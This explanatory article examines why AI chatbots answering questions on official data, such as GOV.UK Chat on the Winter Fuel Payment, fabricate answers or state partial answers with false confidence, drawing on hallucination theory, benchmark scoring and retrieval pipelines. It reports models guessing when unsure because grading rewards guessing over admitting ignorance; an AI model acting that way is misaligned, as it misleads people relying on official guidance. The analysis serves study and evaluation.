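# Fabricated answers and false confidence in AI systems built on official data

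## What fabrication and false confidence mean when the source is official

Official data is the guidance, rules, records and statistics that a public body publishes under its own authority, such as the tax pages of a government website or a monthly inflation figure. People used to find it through a search engine, a helpline or an advice bureau. Many now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and some governments have built their own. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text. They are often useful, but they sometimes invent an answer, or give part of one as if it were the whole, when a careful official would have said "I don't know".

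### One question, four replies

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people on low incomes, tried out the UK government's new assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) includes a question like one a pensioner might type on a phone. The person mentions a pension of £33,000 and asks, "do I need to give you back my heating payment?"

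The heating payment is the Winter Fuel Payment, which the government sends to pensioners each year. According to the GOV.UK page *If your income is over £35,000*, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC, the tax authority) takes the payment back from anyone whose total income is above that sum, and a partner's income does not count. The rule still stood in November 2026, when Baroness Sherlock restated it for the Department for Work and Pensions in UK Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2026). The pensioner could get any of these replies:

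- A correct one: "It depends on your total income for the tax year. If your pension and everything else come to more than £35,000, HMRC will take the payment back, usually through your tax code. Otherwise you keep it."
- An invented one: "Yes. Anyone with a pension above £30,000 must return the payment within 60 days on form WFP-60."
- One that leaves out a condition: "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."
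- An admission: "I can't tell from this, because you have only mentioned your pension. Do you have any other income?"

Three of these are illustrations, but the "No" is real and opened a reply from GOV.UK Chat. That answer is right if the pension is the person's only income, but another £2,500 from a part-time job would make it wrong. The reply then suggested checking total income against the threshold and linked to the right guidance. LITRG credited it for that, but worried that someone would read only the first line.

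On a phone screen, the invented reply and the bare "No" look much like the correct one. All three are fluent and polite, and the invented one is the most precise. They look alike because of how a language model writes. Training adjusts the model on a very large body of text until it can estimate which words are likely to follow which. Given a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true. Engineers can give the model the right official page before it starts, which helps a great deal, but the model still writes in the same way.

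In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer had the right form, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Three settings

It matters a good deal where the person asks.

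A government's own assistant works from a closed collection of documents. The Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat in the government's app in May 2026. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), it uses only guidance from GOV.UK and links to the pages behind each answer. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and the model then writes an answer from the passages found. Portugal has had an assistant on its gov.pt portal since January 2025, which covers more than 2,300 public services according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026).

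A general chatbot isn't restricted to official sources. It may answer from what it learned in training, or search the open web, where government pages appear alongside forum posts and companies selling tax refunds. Many people use these tools. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that 54% of UK adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that three-quarters of online adults at least sometimes read the AI summaries above search results.

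The third setting is a tool that returns official statistics. IMF's *StatGPT* (2026) describes one in which the model only writes a structured query to an official database, which returns the figure. The IMF's statisticians chose this design because the ordinary chatbots they tested often gave figures that looked reasonable but were wrong. A genuine figure can also mislead. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that reference periods and revision footnotes are lost as a figure passes from the statistical office through an AI assistant to the reader, who then cannot judge whether the number fits the question.

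### The terms

A fabrication is a specific, plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that the system had no adequate basis for making. Most writers call this hallucination. The British government's *About GOV.UK Chat* says AI tools hallucinate when "they confidently provide false information or facts", and Kalai and colleagues write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods".

Both phrases combine two faults, fabrication and false confidence. False confidence means stating an answer with more certainty than its chance of being right warrants. Form WFP-60 is a fabrication stated with false confidence. The bare "No" shows false confidence without fabrication, because the threshold behind it is real but the answer settles a matter that the pensioner's question left open. A lucky guess stated as fact is also false confidence, even though it turns out to be true.

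Abstention means declining to answer because the system does not know or cannot tell. It differs from refusal, where a request is forbidden. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of this ability, counts "I don't know", a statement of uncertainty, and a reply that answers only part of the question as abstentions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about UK government services, counts an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, and a reply that only points out a mistaken assumption as an abstention. Because the definitions differ, abstention rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

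Civil servants seem to value openness about a model's limits for its own sake. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports that advisers to a Dutch government project distinguished factuality (answering correctly) from honesty (acknowledging when the model cannot or should not answer). They clearly preferred a model that is open about its limits to one that is fluent but unreliable.

Groundedness is the degree to which an answer says only what the retrieved passages support. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists it as one of six criteria, along with factual accuracy and factual completeness. An answer can stick to the retrieved page and get every fact right but still omit the condition that decides the reader's case. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that answers assessors marked inaccurate had often dealt with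 some parts of the question and missed others.

### Faithful to the source, or true

An answer can be faithful to its source but false, or true but unfaithful to its source. Researchers who study automatic summaries encountered this problem early but have never quite agreed on terms. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some authors measure factuality against knowledge of the world, while others measure it against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is a hallucination, even though water is odorless.

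Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the difference precisely in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They split an answer into separate claims and compare these with a reference text. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if the reference does not support even one of its claims. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a false specific statement, such as a wrong date or number. Under both criteria, a wrong answer is a hallucination, as is a correct answer with a false detail added, while a plain correct answer is not. Only the faithfulness criterion also counts a correct answer as a hallucination when it includes a true detail that the reference lacks.

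One such detail concerns the heating payment. HMRC's *PAYE14020*, a page of the tax authority's internal manual, lists an exemption for people who received certain benefits, including Universal Credit, during a set week in September. *If your income is over £35,000* does not mention this exemption. Suppose an assistant retrieved only the page that omits the exemption but included it in its answer anyway. The addition would be true and useful to some readers, but ungrounded. Whether to count it as an error depends on the purpose. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the usual target for RAG systems. There is a practical case for that target, because a reader who follows the link cannot confirm a claim that is not on the page, and the next unsupported addition may be false.

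The opposite failure, an answer that matches its source but is wrong, is worse because checks against the source won't catch it. Carer's Allowance is a weekly benefit for people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week, and it stops if they earn more than a set limit. That limit is £196 a week in the BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report*, from November 2025, but £204 for 2026/27. An assistant that draws on an old page could still give £196 today.

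Updating the page would fix that, but it would not have helped with the rule on averaging. From April 2015 to September 2025, the official guidance on how carers should average irregular earnings "did not accurately reflect the law", as the government conceded in *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. Officials are now reviewing more than 200,000 cases, and around 25,000 carers may have debts reduced, cancelled or refunded. A perfectly grounded assistant would have repeated the faulty guidance for a decade. The factual-correctness criterion counts any contradiction of the reference as an error, so with the guidance as the reference, it would have marked a legally correct answer as wrong.

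### Questions the system cannot answer

A question is unanswerable if a system cannot answer it correctly from the information it has, even if an answer exists elsewhere. At least seven kinds of unanswerable question arise with official data.

| Kind | Example | What a sound reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | How many people on Carer's Allowance are left-handed? | That no such figure exists |
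| Not yet published | On 5 December 2026: what was UK inflation this month? | The latest figure and the month it covers |
| False premise | How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance? | A correction of the premise |
| Missing personal circumstances | My pension is £33,000; do I repay the heating payment? | A request for total income |
| Needs a private record | Why did my tax code change? | A route to the person's own tax record |
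| Outside the remit | Which bank should I open an ISA with? | What the assistant covers |
| Official sources in conflict | In 2024: how do I average my earnings for Carer's Allowance? | Both positions, and which has legal force |

The ISA question comes from a real test that the consumer organisation Which? ran on six AI tools in September 2025. An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the yearly allowance was £20,000 at the time. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake in the question and gave advice that could have led someone to pay in more than the rules allow.

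Researchers have drawn up similar lists for general use. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into those with unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective matter, missing context and unclear intent. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) covers systems tied to one document collection and adds the "out-of-database" request, which is relevant to the collection but has no answer in it. Peng, Choubey and colleagues rate false premises as easy for models to handle and underspecified requests as hard. The ISA result suggests that false premises are harder than this rating implies, at least when a general chatbot answers a question containing a plausible but wrong number.

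Neither list has a separate category for private records or for official sources that disagree. GDS found that some people in its pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which GOV.UK Chat does not offer. Conflict between sources is harder to deal with, because the system may have no evidence of it. An assistant restricted to guidance, for example, would not have had access to the regulations that the Carer's Allowance guidance misdescribed.

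The right response also varies by kind, so always answering "I don't know" would miss many chances to help. GDS found that GOV.UK Chat was failing to answer some people only because of how they had phrased their question, so it enabled the assistant to ask clarifying questions.

### Why official data is a special case

Most questions about public services have one authoritative source, so Majithia and colleagues grade models against GOV.UK text alone, whereas tests of general knowledge might search the whole web. An answer that contradicts GOV.UK on a tax threshold is therefore plainly wrong. Statistical questions are less clear-cut. In *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) describes a simple request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries that has twenty possible sources, several of them official, and involves measures with names as similar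 as gross domestic product and gross domestic income.

The rules also have many exceptions. One government page has to serve readers of every age, nationality and income, so it contains many conditional sentences, and an answer for one reader has to pick out the conditions that apply. Majithia and colleagues thought this was hard enough that they gave their LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, prepared answers for comparison instead of whole pages. They expected the prepared answers to start going out of date almost as soon as they released them, because GOV.UK changes constantly.

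In a survey of more than 4,000 UK adults for Which?, 34% believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. That belief is correct for a government assistant, which makes it harder for readers to suspect the occasional bad answer. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users found the assistant more capable than they had expected of a government chatbot, and that the team was trying not to overstate what the tool can do. LITRG points out that taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right, whatever the chatbot tells them.

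How much a wrong answer matters depends on the rule. The pensioner who trusts a wrong "No" will probably find only a changed tax code, since HMRC recovers the payment automatically. A carer who trusts a wrong earnings limit can lose far more. The BBC reported that carers who earned a penny too much had to repay the whole week's allowance, then £83.30, and that failing to declare a change in earnings properly brought a £50 penalty. The Open Data Institute, where several of the CitizenQuery researchers work, concludes that for questions like these "no advice is better than bad advice". That seems right for the carer but is less obvious for the pensioner, because an assistant that declines too readily sends people back to the pages they had found too hard to use.

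## Why language models guess when they do not know

The safe reply to most unanswerable questions is to say that they can't be answered. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) explains why language models so often write something else. It grew out of the September 2025 preprint that contains the birthday test described earlier. According to the paper, the first stage of training makes fabrication likely even when every sentence in the training text is true. Later stages could remove the tendency, but developers compare their models on tests that give zero for both a wrong guess and an "I don't know".

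### From writing to judging

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues compared writing with the easier task of judging whether a finished statement is valid, and used the comparison to find a lower limit on how often a base model writes something false. They counted "I don't know" as valid.

Imagine a test of judging. Half of its items come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The tester sets a cutoff, equal to 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, and reads any probability above it as "valid". The theorem is then:

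error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible falsehoods. V/E is usually small because a fee, for example, has one correct amount and many wrong ones.

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods, so the cutoff is 1/1,000. The falsehoods make up half the test in equal shares, so each is 1/2,000 of it. If the model gives one of them a probability above the cutoff, it gets 1/2,000 of the test wrong but writes that falsehood more than 1/1,000 of the time, over twice as much. The model can also misjudge a true statement by giving it a probability below the cutoff. A well-trained base model places about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. True statements there have a combined probability of at most V/E, so nearly all the rest falls on falsehoods.

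When nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, a model judging them is wrong half the time, and the lower bound on its error rate when writing approaches 100%. An example is the birthday of someone the text never mentions, for whom 364 dates are wrong and one is right.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model places above the cutoff and the probability the training text places there. It measures a weak form of calibration, which concerns the model's internal probabilities and not the confidence it states to a reader. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the gap were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never write a falsehood, but its δ would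 be very large, because ordinary text seldom consists of admissions of ignorance.

### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how much fabrication to expect for facts that follow no pattern. It uses the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

In an invented collection of 100 million statements about official charges and thresholds, 80 million give national figures, such as the £35,000 income limit for the heating payment, each of which recurs many times on government pages, in newspapers and on charity websites. The other 20 million give local figures that each appear only once, such as a council's fee for collecting an old sofa. The singleton rate is therefore 20%, and the theorem predicts that a base model will fabricate answers to at least about 20% of questions about these charges and thresholds.

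The proof allows a model to memorise everything in its training text, including a fee that appears once, so the model may still get the sofa fee right. One-off facts matter because they help estimate how many facts are missing from the text altogether. Alan Turing devised the method: if one in five of the statements collected so far is the only one of its kind, then about one in five of the next batch will concern something new. A collection full of one-off council fees has therefore probably missed many other councils' fees. When someone asks about one of those, the base model has learned the usual form of a fee but has not seen the correct amount.

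For national figures that are repeated widely, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem does not predict errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get countries' capitals wrong, which are also repeated widely.

The full bound subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, and N is the number of training statements. If every charge could plausibly be any whole number of pounds from £1 to £100, E is 99 and the first correction is about 2 percentage points. With N at 100 million, the second is about 1.5 points, which leaves a minimum of roughly 16.5%, less δ. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 6%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no information. The bound is therefore useful only for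 very large collections, which are what developers use.

The researchers also prove that the singleton rate is close to the lowest fabrication rate a calibrated base model can achieve under these assumptions. In this example, a calibrated model that memorised every fact it met, and picked at random among plausible amounts for the rest, would fabricate on just under 20% of questions.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that fabrication rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, made the model less calibrated, as expected from the theory, and in some cases halved fabrication.

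### What one-off facts do not explain

The second theorem assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. Council fees only partly fit this assumption, because neighbouring councils may charge similar amounts and many fees are round numbers. A model can therefore sometimes guess well, although a fee that is £5 out is still wrong. The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Residents probably ask about their own council proportionally more often than the web mentions it, in which case the true error rate would be higher than the formula gives.

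The singleton rate does not easily explain invented references. Writers cite books and articles repeatedly, on personal pages, in reading lists and in other papers, so the rate for publications should be low. Yet made-up citations are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

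The preprint treats such poor fit as a separate cause of error. Its simplest example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Modern models have subtler versions of the problem. The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, which makes counting letters awkward.

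Two further causes of error matter for official data. A base model may repeat errors in its training text, such as an outdated benefit rate on a forum. Other errors occur because the right answer depends on facts missing from the conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about mobiles. The same problem affects the pensioner who mentioned only a pension. The theory does not cover this kind of mistake because it classifies replies using the question alone.

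### How grading rewards a guess

The theorems are about base models, but the public uses models that have had much more training. To explain why those models still fabricate answers, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers test them.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model picks someone's birthday at random. As a result, choosing models by their scores can favor those that guess over those that answer "I don't know".

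Two OpenAI models show this on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

In the first round, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, with no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first round because it declined questions that it would sometimes have got right.

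Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fabricated answer.

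Guessing is sometimes useful, though. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in work such as programming. A programmer can run doubtful code to see whether it works, while someone asking about a benefit rule usually has no similar way to check the answer.

### The correctness threshold

The traditional remedy is to penalise wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average:

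*p* − L(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p*(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering is worthwhile only when:

*p* > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so any guess is worthwhile. It rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. If a wrong answer about a carer's earnings limit does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an assistant should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. For a question about library opening hours, 50% might be enough.

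Penalties of this kind are decades old. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, as students do. Without a stated penalty, two developers could reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be, and no single model would suit both. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties added to existing benchmarks, because separate tests for hallucination attract little attention.

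### The experiment on four models

In February 2026, the researchers put the SimpleQA questions to four models to see whether stated penalties would change which methods look worthwhile. They compared each model's ordinary replies with its replies under a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands. Otherwise, the reply becomes "I don't know".

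Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
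| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check lowered every model's score. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points, from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers (the first column minus the second) fell by 30 points, from 44% of questions to 14%. Most people who rely on official information would accept that exchange, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

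The check helped all four models when the prompt stated the scoring. But when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column therefore come from a different procedure. The last column is a fairer test of the original check, and there GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

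Stating the penalty also improved scores without any check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models could adjust how often they guessed. But they did not adjust enough, since at penalties of 3 and 9 all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that a developer who relied on accuracy scores would be led away from a useful method, but not how often developers let such scores decide. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers do, and three of the four have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know. They also have an interest in an explanation that blames the whole field's tests more than any one company's training. They concede that people seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A public body could write one into its assistant's standing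 instructions, but the experiment doesn't show how well a model would follow such an instruction on questions about benefits or tax.

### What later training adds

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones they preferred. The preprint cites evidence that this training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

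It could also encourage false confidence. A rater who has no time to look up a council's sofa fee must judge largely by the prose, and "£35, payable online" reads better than "I'm not sure". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence from this kind of training among the causes. The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The grading instructions for WildBench, a prominent test, do rank a flawed answer above an unhelpful one.

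Developers also use reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", a guess that might be right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. The model will therefore learn to guess, even if nobody looks at leaderboards.

OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards, the match was worse. This decline could be a result of reducing fabrication, since by the first theorem a model that never fabricates must be poorly calibrated in the sense of δ. It could also come from training that made the model too sure of itself.

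The preprint also cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training a model on new facts first lowered the rate of fabrication and later raised it. A department that plans to train a model on its own guidance would want to watch for that later rise.

### Inside the model

The theory treats a model as a list of probabilities. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal parts that tip a model towards answering. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on three collections of questions. The first contains questions with no definite answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several documents, one of which may be missing. The last two resemble what a government assistant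 faces when its search fails to find the right page.

The researchers measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it wrote its first word. They took its score for the most likely opening of an answer, such as "According to", and subtracted its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result means the model leaned towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the result matched what the model then wrote.

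This measure helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these as cases where the model has signs that it should abstain but answers anyway.

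To find the components that lead a model to answer or abstain, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component in every layer of the network. They trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, first under pressure to open every gate and then under pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stayed open under pressure to close promotes answering, and one whose gate stayed shut under pressure to open promotes abstention. Most gates followed the pressure. The components whose gates did not made up between 2% and 12% of each model, with a median of about 5%.

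Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and often acted too late or too weakly to overcome the models' tendency to answer. When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost stopped declining questions they could answer. Even when the researchers amplified the abstention components a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

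Switching off the components that promote answering unexpectedly made the model answer more often. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them damages that ability.

A small classifier that read these components made the right decision about whether to answer in 81% of cases, 12 percentage points better than the models' own tendencies, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The method also worked on two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but the study did not include the much larger commercial systems that most people use. The study covers only questions that have no answer in the material, so it does not explain why a model gives the wrong fee when the right one was available. The list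 of phrases counted as abstentions is also incomplete, because a model can express doubt in many ways.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Several researchers have argued that no language model can be free of hallucination, for reasons unrelated to training text or grading. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. If every possible model and every possible question are listed in order, the correct answers can be defined so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second differs from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. A further theorem extends this to infinitely many questions for each model.

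Mohsin and colleagues add an argument from the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a language model answered yes or no to all such questions and made only finitely many mistakes. Adding a list of corrections to the model would then produce the program that Turing proved impossible. A model that answers every such question must therefore be wrong infinitely often.

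These arguments show that no system can answer every possible question correctly, whatever its design and however much training it gets. They apply equally to a second model used to check the first.

Both proofs count any failure to give the correct answer as a failure of the model, even if the model declines to answer. Mohsin and colleagues write that declining an undecidable question reveals "incompleteness", and *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is a reasonable definition of an imperfect system, but an incomplete system need not fabricate answers, and this matters for public services. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent an official fee, for example, though it would be of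 limited use.

The diagonal argument also defines the truth specifically to contradict the models, which is not how councils set their fees. And it does not show how often errors would occur in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges caution in drawing practical conclusions from such proofs.

Mohsin and colleagues make a stronger argument about facts that follow no pattern. A model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of them, and learning them takes a very large number of examples. This agrees with the singleton theorem and limits how many questions a model can answer correctly from memory, but the model can still decline the rest. So fabrication seems close to inevitable in a calibrated base model, but avoidable in principle after further training if the model leaves some questions unanswered.

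### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test that measures this directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and business. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

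The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misunderstand. It is:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

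Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, a hallucination rate of 4%. The scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, imply that it guesses far more readily. It has the best accuracy on the current version, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is above 50%. Both are leading models, and both were instructed to abstain when unsure. A gap that wide is hard to explain by what can and cannot be computed. It suggests that developers have considerable control over how readily a model guesses, which fits the argument about incentives better.

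A model can have a high rate but few wrong answers overall, as Claude Fable 5.2 does. Conversely, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. A low rate means that a model seldom guesses, but it does not indicate how much the model can answer.

Rates have changed quickly. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models tested had more right answers than wrong ones, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5's rate at high effort was 81%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

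Developers' own figures can be far lower because they measure other things. Fortune (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra to show that the company first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. Neither figure is comparable to a rate from AA-Omniscience.

The incentives may also be shifting. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of the firm's widely quoted overall index, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. A developer who wants to rank high on the index has at least some reason to train a model to abstain.

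AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall unaided, while an assistant such as GOV.UK Chat has official pages to work from and so should have to guess on far fewer questions. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading during training still rewards guessing when the search returns nothing useful.

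## How an assistant turns official pages into an answer, and where errors enter

Official pages are a better source for a model than its memory, but errors can still enter at every step between the page and the reply. This section uses GOV.UK Chat as its example because the Government Digital Service (GDS) has published a lot about how it works. It follows the pensioner's question about the heating payment to show what each step does. GDS has not published a log of how the system handled that question, so some details are illustrative.

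GDS used RAG rather than fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the pages themselves. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, GDS's archived account of the project, RAG gives more accurate and relevant answers because GOV.UK changes so often. When a benefit rate goes up, the search index only needs the new page, whereas a fine-tuned model would have to be trained again.

### Preparing the pages

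GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *DSIT*, an official transparency record from October 2025, estimates that about 100,000 remain for the assistant after filtering. The filter discards whole documents based on information about them (metadata), such as document type. Its main purpose is to keep out personal data, but it also removes content that GDS considers unsuitable for a chatbot.

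Filtering does harm when it removes something a reader needs. LITRG reports that GOV.UK Chat does not draw on HMRC's internal manuals. One of those manuals contains the rule that exempts people on certain benefits from repaying the heating payment. Unless a guidance page also mentions the exemption, the assistant has no official text it can use to tell a pensioner about it, however well the later steps work.

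The software then splits each remaining page into passages, or chunks. A chunk is usually one heading and the text under it, according to *govuk-chat*, the developers' introduction to the code. The 100,000 pages yield about 700,000 chunks. An early version, described in Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), processed whole pages and sometimes failed to answer because a page was too long for the model. Splitting by heading also lets the assistant link to the relevant part of a page. That was one reason the team rejected a Google service that could only split text by size, according to *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), a record of the decision.

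Splitting a page into passages can separate a rule from its condition. Suppose a page has a sentence under "Income limit" about repaying the money if income is over £35,000. Further down, under "What counts as income", it lists wages, rent and savings interest. If the search finds only the passage about the limit, the model can compare a £33,000 pension with the £35,000 limit, but it has no sign that wages from a part-time job matter. GDS sends each passage to the model with a description of its page and the headings above it, which gives some context but can't restore a condition from elsewhere on the page.

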